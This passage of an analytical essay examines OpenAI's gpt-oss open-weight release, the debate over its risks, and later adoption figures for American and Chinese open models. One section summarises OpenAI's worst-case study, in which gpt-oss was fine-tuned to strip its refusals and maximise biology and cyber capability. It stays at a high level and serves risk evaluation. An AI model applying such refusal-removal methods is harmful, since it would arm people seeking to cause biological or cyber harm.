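Evans's explanation, that OpenAI came to value relevance over principle, accounts for this better, because Altman changed his tone within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release. It also fits both of Lambert's explanations, since a company can fear irrelevance and still choose the cheapest way to avoid it.

OpenAI's later conduct can help distinguish between the explanations. If it only wanted to clear the ground for GPT-5, it had no reason to keep its open models current afterwards. Regular releases that kept pace with its small API models would suggest that it had stopped relying on those models for income, while a new release after each Chinese advance would support Evans's explanation. It would also help to know whether OpenAI's API income from small models fell after August 2025 and whether the company minded. Internal plans from the spring of 2025 would be better evidence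 than any of this.

### What OpenAI's leaders feared in 2023

Lambert also thought the release showed that the "major concerns over open models" of OpenAI's leaders in 2023 were overblown. He did not quote them, but the best-known statement is from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who told The Verge in March 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its work so openly. Sutskever expected everyone to see within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise, because AI would become extremely powerful. He also said that competition was a stronger reason than safety, for the moment, to keep the details of GPT-4 secret.

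In May 2023, Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed international oversight of superintelligence but wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to develop models below a significant capability threshold. A model like gpt-oss would presumably fall below it. Sutskever's warning was mainly about later and much stronger systems, so the safe release of a model comparable to o4-mini cannot refute it. Lambert's criticism is stronger against the view that models of GPT-4's generation were already too dangerous to publish.

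Lambert's own claim is narrower than the word "overblown" suggests. He wrote that the marginal risks had proved less extreme than many people thought, "at least for text only", and that models that also handle images or other media were far riskier. Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools, while absolute risk is the total harm people could do with the model. If a free model already answers a dangerous question as well as the new model does, the new model adds almost no marginal risk on that question, however harmful the answer is.

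Lambert believed that Meta and the Chinese developers had shown OpenAI "that there was no risk here". That claim is too strong, because their releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss by making comparable models available but did not change the absolute risk.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. Developers had usually tested open models by checking how often they refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI also cannot withdraw a downloaded model or add protections to it. The researchers therefore assumed an attacker with expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of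 dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets a threshold called "High". A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, which they would not otherwise have had, to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. The framework also covers AI that improves itself. Wallace and colleagues left that out of the fine-tuning because they thought the model was far below the threshold and that a little more training would not change this.

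The fine-tuned biology model was good at answering written questions. On long questions about biological threats it beat an expert baseline of about 20%, while the model as released scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model was much weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which OpenAI tested with 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. An expert at the 80th percentile of the twelve who took the test scored 36.4%, and every model scored less.

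Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one biology test and lower on the rest of their main set. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests, on which the model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, so it added them to the comparison. It concluded that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Mowshowitz instead saw "a potentially substantial jump" in one of the charts. Wallace and colleagues themselves called the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally the most capable open model and said the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. But they had not fine-tuned the competing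 models or given them the same tools, so their comparison probably exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss.

The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. OpenAI also built five simulated networks, and no model broke into any of them without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. They noted that this might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

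OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. Three outside reviewers examined the method: the AI evaluator METR, SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked most urgent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised OpenAI for publishing which recommendations it had rejected. He also pointed out that OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, then quietly dropped the promise.

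The result is still an estimate, because the training data was limited, the tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Greenblatt saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance.

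Lambert had expected a paper on new methods to stop people from fine-tuning the safety training away. Wallace and colleagues offered no such methods. They found that an attacker could disable the refusals without making the model less capable, and they listed ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning among the things that still "need to be developed". That month, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, who were not at OpenAI, published a paper closer to Lambert's description, *Deep Ignorance*. They reported that leaving dangerous material out of pretraining made open-weight models harder to tamper with. OpenAI had also filtered its data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction.

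### The objection about stronger models

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had applied a sensible rule by staying below an absolute limit and not making things substantially worse than other open models already had. He worried about developers applying the relative part of the rule repeatedly. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology, and every developer considers three points insignificant. After ten releases the score has risen by thirty points, and nobody has broken the rule. The baseline rose in a similar way, on a small scale, when two new Chinese models came out during OpenAI's own test.

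Wallace and colleagues made the same objection to their own method. They warned that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements", and so asked developers to consider absolute risk as well. If progress continued at a similar pace, they expected even small open models might reach High. An absolute limit stops this gradual increase, but only at the companies that observe it. Mowshowitz conceded that if the others were going to publish regardless, OpenAI's small addition hardly mattered. He still called the release "a huge mistake", mainly because competitors could learn from the model's exposed reasoning.

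David Manheim, another AI safety researcher, thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to a bioterrorist than what was already available. He said OpenAI had released it about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar", and he still opposed publishing the weights of frontier models. These views are consistent, because the comparison with what was already available supports this release but would have to be repeated for the next model.

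The argument became more urgent in 2026. Wallace and colleagues had found in August 2025 that the best models were still well below the level of expert attackers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos made that finding out of date, and its cybersecurity abilities led some people to call for limits on open weights. According to 4o4 AI, a site that summarises AI news, Lambert replied that people had raised similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both had passed. He admitted that Mythos was a more nuanced case. He argued that his critics wrongly treated the gap between closed and open models as fixed and forgot that someone who downloads weights also needs the computing power and tools to use them.

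The history is the weakest part of this reply, because two false alarms about weaker models are little evidence about a stronger one. The point about computing power is good for models with a trillion parameters, which need a rack of expensive chips, but it is much less reassuring for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single chip. Lambert argued that gpt-oss was commercially important because almost anyone could run it cheaply, and that includes attackers.

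Neither side has much evidence of actual misuse. OpenAI can look for criminals among its API users and has published reports on those it found. Nobody can similarly monitor people who run gpt-oss on their own machines, so a lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened.

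## What the release changed between American and Chinese open models

Lambert launched the ATOM Project, his campaign for American open models, one day before OpenAI released gpt-oss. He welcomed the new models but didn't think they would do much to stop the Chinese developers. Later figures mostly support his view. gpt-oss did far better than a newcomer's models usually do, but the Chinese lead still grew.

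### The position in summer 2025

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) divides the years since ChatGPT into three periods. Europe led first, thanks to two models from the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama 3 then made the United States dominant in 2024. Chinese developers took over after DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, and Llama 4 did not win back Meta's users.

The best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Chinese models did not pass American models in total downloads until late July 2025, about a week before gpt-oss came out. Lambert was already alarmed by then. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in mid-July, he wrote on Interconnects that it was a second "DeepSeek moment" and that he hoped the United States would not need a third.

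Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* presents the ATOM Project as an effort to attract investment in open models and research, and as a community movement, not a fundraising drive. Part of the argument is about who sets the standard, since researchers and start-ups build on whichever open model is the usual choice. In his notes on The Curve, an AI conference in October 2025, Lambert said a large theme of his talk there was the danger of ceding "ownership of a global standard to China". He complained that the subject had become his "side hustle" because so few people were working on it.

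Some companies also avoid Chinese models because they don't trust them, even on their own servers, where the weights cannot send anything back to China. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a comment on one of Lambert's posts, attributed this distrust to secret training data. Without knowing what is in the data, nobody can rule out that a model will put back doors into the code it writes or bring "Chinese values" into Western business systems. A company that chooses gpt-oss for this reason is trusting an American supplier, and has no better way to inspect the model.

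In a note from November 2025, The ATOM Project said that about 20 American laboratories were releasing good open models, a number similar to China's, but that many of the American ones released smaller models under stricter licences.

According to VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models*, Lambert wrote on X that gpt-oss was "unlikely to meaningfully slow down" Qwen because of Qwen's usability, performance and variety, and that OpenAI had a "long path back". The X user teortaxesTex, a DeepSeek enthusiast, predicted that nobody would train a good derivative model from gpt-oss. In September, Lambert warned in *On China's open source AI trajectory* that the Chinese dominance of that summer might be "foreshadowing" of a wider gap.

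### How to measure adoption

The developer of an open model can see almost nothing of its use after people download it, whereas a company that sells an API model knows how much its customers use it. Lambert and Brand therefore combine three indirect measures of use for about 1,500 language models.

The first is downloads from Hugging Face, which counts every web request for a model's files. If a software firm's automated tests fetch a small model 50 times a day, they add about 1,500 downloads a month. A bank that fetches gpt-oss-120b once and serves it to 10,000 employees adds one. This way of counting raises the totals for small models most, and models under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads in the report. The count also leaves out other sites, such as ModelScope, and copies that cloud companies keep for their customers. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain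 the state of open models* calls it "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

Lambert and Brand also removed abnormal spikes from their figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones, so some of the growth since then may be the kind of noise they had filtered out before. This makes the growth rates less reliable, though it probably doesn't explain a gap of hundreds of millions of downloads.

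The second measure is the number of derivative models. People who publish a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent, and Lambert and Brand count the tagged models that have more than five downloads. They leave out copies that only convert a model to another file format. The count is a better guide to what researchers and hobbyists build on, but it misses every model that a company fine-tunes and does not publish. Spam can also distort it, as it did in June 2024.

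The third comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and records how many tokens each one processes. Token counts reflect actual use much more closely than downloads do. However, OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand only the ten most used open models for each month. In their report, Meta's share falls from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, which must mean that no Llama model reached the top ten. People may still have been using Llama. The shares also change very quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the tokens.

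Lambert both publishes these figures and uses them to campaign, but anyone can look up the current Hugging Face counts, and the list of models he tracks is public. Lambert and Brand also say that the three measures support the same conclusion.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Total downloads make it hard to tell whether a large model is doing well, because a small one can easily get ten times as many. The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) compares a model only with others of similar size, at the same age:

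RAM = the model's downloads after *t* days ÷ the tenth-highest download count in its size class after *t* days

Lambert and Brand use seven size classes and calculate the score at fixed points from 7 to 365 days after release. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-placed model at the same age.

gpt-oss-120b belongs to the class from 100 to 250 billion parameters. After 180 days it had 21.5 million downloads. The tenth-highest count at that age was about 1.06 million, and 21.5 divided by 1.06 gives a score of about 20.3. These are the scores for four recent models in the class:

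| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 19.19 | 13.09 | 13.68 | 21.68 | 20.31 |
| Nemotron Super 120B (Nvidia) | 16.96 | 14.94 | 10.96 | – | – |
| Qwen 3.5 122B (Alibaba) | 7.38 | 7.27 | 6.71 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.1 (MiniMax) | 4.16 | 1.19 | 0.68 | 0.78 | – |

Many models, such as MiniMax M2.1, get a burst of attention and then fade. The most impressive result in the table is that gpt-oss-120b scored higher after six months than after one week.

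The score is less impressive than it looks because the class includes models from 2024, such as Mixtral 8x22B, which came out when far fewer people were downloading open models. That makes it easier for a newer model to score well. Qwen 3.5 122B is a fairer comparison. It came out half a year after gpt-oss, when the market was larger, but had only about half as many downloads after 60 days (3.2 million against 6.5 million).

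The formula has also changed. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) originally divided by the median of the top ten models in each class. That version gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 40 at 90 days, nearly twice the later figure, for almost the same number of downloads, so scores from different editions can't be compared.

Lambert hoped RAM would identify important models within 30 to 90 days. It seems to have missed at least one, DeepSeek V3.2, which scored only 0.59 at 90 days, with 648,000 downloads, but had 16 million by 23 May 2026 and was fourth in its class. Either people started using it late or an automated system began downloading it repeatedly, and the download count doesn't show which.

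### What gpt-oss achieved

In October 2025, gpt-oss-20b had 5.6 million downloads and gpt-oss-120b had 3.2 million. By the end of the year, the two together had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models, or all of Mistral's. Interconnects described them as the only models from a new provider in the second half of 2025 that showed early signs of affecting the overall balance.

Downloads kept growing. By March 2026 OpenAI had 79 million, against 30.7 million for Nvidia, 14.8 million for Ai2 and 8.6 million for IBM over roughly the same period. As of 23 May, gpt-oss-20b was the most downloaded model ever among those with 10 to 50 billion parameters, with 68.3 million downloads, followed by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 37.6 million. gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, six times as many as the next model in its own size class. That was also well above the 24.8 million for DeepSeek R1,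 which is much larger and had been available for longer.

Some of gpt-oss-20b's downloads may come from software tests. Lambert and Brand point out that developers often test their programs on a small model of each new design, and gpt-oss-20b is the smaller of the only two models OpenAI released with this design. The larger model is less convenient for testing, so its download figures are probably better evidence of real interest.

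In May 2026 Lambert concluded from the success of gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Google's Gemma 4 that many people will adopt an American laboratory's model if it has roughly competitive scores and "a truly permissive license". Google had just switched Gemma to Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Three successes are limited evidence for a general rule, but they fit his argument on release day that OpenAI's name and licence would make gpt-oss spread quickly.

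### Qwen's lead

None of this stopped the Chinese models from pulling away. The table gives Lambert and Brand's cumulative downloads by the region where the developer has its headquarters:

| Region | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

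China's lead over the United States was 23 million downloads just before gpt-oss came out and 428 million in March 2026. Without OpenAI's 79 million downloads, the lead would have been about 507 million, assuming none of those users would have chosen another American model. By this estimate, gpt-oss made the lead about a sixth smaller. Llama still accounted for 476 million of the American total, although Meta had stopped updating it.

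Most of the Chinese total belongs to Qwen, which had 942 million downloads by March. It had 153.6 million in February, nearly twice the total for OpenAI's two models since their release. Qwen3.5 launched that month, but Qwen also had more downloads in December than eight other leading developers combined, 87.5 million to 61.3 million. Much of its advantage comes from very small models. Six Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer had as many downloads in February as OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu together. OpenAI released nothing that small, so it had no model in the size range where most downloads occur.

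Derivative models are the best test of Lambert's forecast about Qwen, and they strongly support it. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. February may have been unusual, since Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share from May 2025 onwards as "40% or more", but even 40% is far above anyone else's share. Llama had 11% in February, and Gemma usually had about 10%. Chinese models together had 70% and European models 4%, which leaves roughly 5% for all the other American developers, including OpenAI.

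People downloaded gpt-oss in great numbers but rarely published anything built on it, as one would expect from a finished reasoning model with no base model and awkward four-bit weights. It suits people who want to run a model as it is. teortaxesTex's prediction looks right about the number of derivatives, but the count doesn't measure their quality, and companies may have fine-tuned many more in private.

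Qwen may be losing some of its popularity with researchers. In May 2026 Lambert reported that Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 had been "tricky to get working" in much post-training research, while he had heard few complaints about Gemma 4. He added that he might have heard fewer complaints about Gemma because fewer researchers were using it.

The swing was even larger on OpenRouter, where Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. American companies contributed to the rise. Cursor, for example, made its Composer coding model by fine-tuning a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model.

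### Other views of the rivalry

Kevin Xu's essay on gpt-oss in Interconnected is subtitled "Finally, some positive-sum competition between the US and China". Xu thinks everyone who uses the models gained from DeepSeek's influence on OpenAI. Market shares cannot measure such a gain, because one country's share can rise only if another's falls. Total downloads fit his view better, since downloads of American models quadrupled in the year to March 2026 even though those models lost their lead.

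Laboratories also learn from each other's publications. Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group told Lambert they had drawn on work by both OpenAI and DeepSeek for the design of their Ling models. They tried DeepSeek's method of training with eight-bit numbers, found that it was sometimes slower than ordinary 16-bit training, and sped it up by merging two steps. Xu's argument is persuasive about technical progress, but it doesn't resolve Lambert's worry about dependence, since American companies can benefit greatly from Chinese models and still be in trouble if they lose access to them.

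Mowshowitz expected Chinese laboratories to distil gpt-oss and worried that they would benefit from its release. A commenter on LessWrong disputed this and also doubted that the model card would help them much. Responding to a suggestion generated by OpenAI's o3-pro that they would copy the software techniques in the card, the commenter said that one was already widely used and that the code for another had been public for months. Adoption figures can't show whether Chinese laboratories distilled gpt-oss, because a laboratory doesn't have to disclose that it trained a model on another model's outputs. Still, a laboratory choosing a model to distil would normally want the strongest one it could get, and gpt-oss was not the strongest available.

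### The position in December 2026

In January 2026 Lambert thought the strength of gpt-oss showed that the United States "could very well have the smartest open models again in 2026". With the year nearly over, American open models still trail. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores in the low 40s on Artificial Analysis's current index, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores about 38.

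The gap has since narrowed. On the Interconnects podcast of 2 December, Lambert measured how far behind an open model was by finding when a closed model first passed its score. By this measure, the American model Ergo, released the day before, was six months behind. American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind and Chinese ones four to six. Lambert was "cautiously very optimistic" and said he might look back on this as the moment when things changed. Ergo replaced Inkling 2 Small, which the start-up Thinking Machines had released only in November, as the top American open model. The American open models Lambert was following most closely now came from companies other than OpenAI.

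Amazon's Ergo comes with a revenue-sharing licence and an acceptable use policy, whereas OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence. Florian Brand said on the podcast that developers had switched to open licences after DeepSeek R1 and were now going "two steps backwards", although Nvidia and Thinking Machines still used very open ones. Ergo will be a useful test of Lambert's rule about American models, because if it does as well as gpt-oss despite its terms, the permissive licence mattered less than he thought.

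Nvidia's future as a supplier is much less certain. It has announced Nemotron 4 Super for the first quarter of 2027, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the main champion of its open models, resigned in November. Lambert expects the generous funding to end. In the same post he agreed with Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, that American open models lack talent more than money, because most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Patel thought Moonshot's staff were probably as good as those at the American laboratories but were held back by a shortage of computing power. The ATOM Project asks mainly for computing power, which would help but, by Patel's account, would not be enough to catch Moonshot.

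Lambert now also sees a political reason for urgency. He said in December that a single cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model could lead to all such models being cut off. He thinks that would be bad policy. It would also leave the American companies that build on them looking for a replacement at very short notice.
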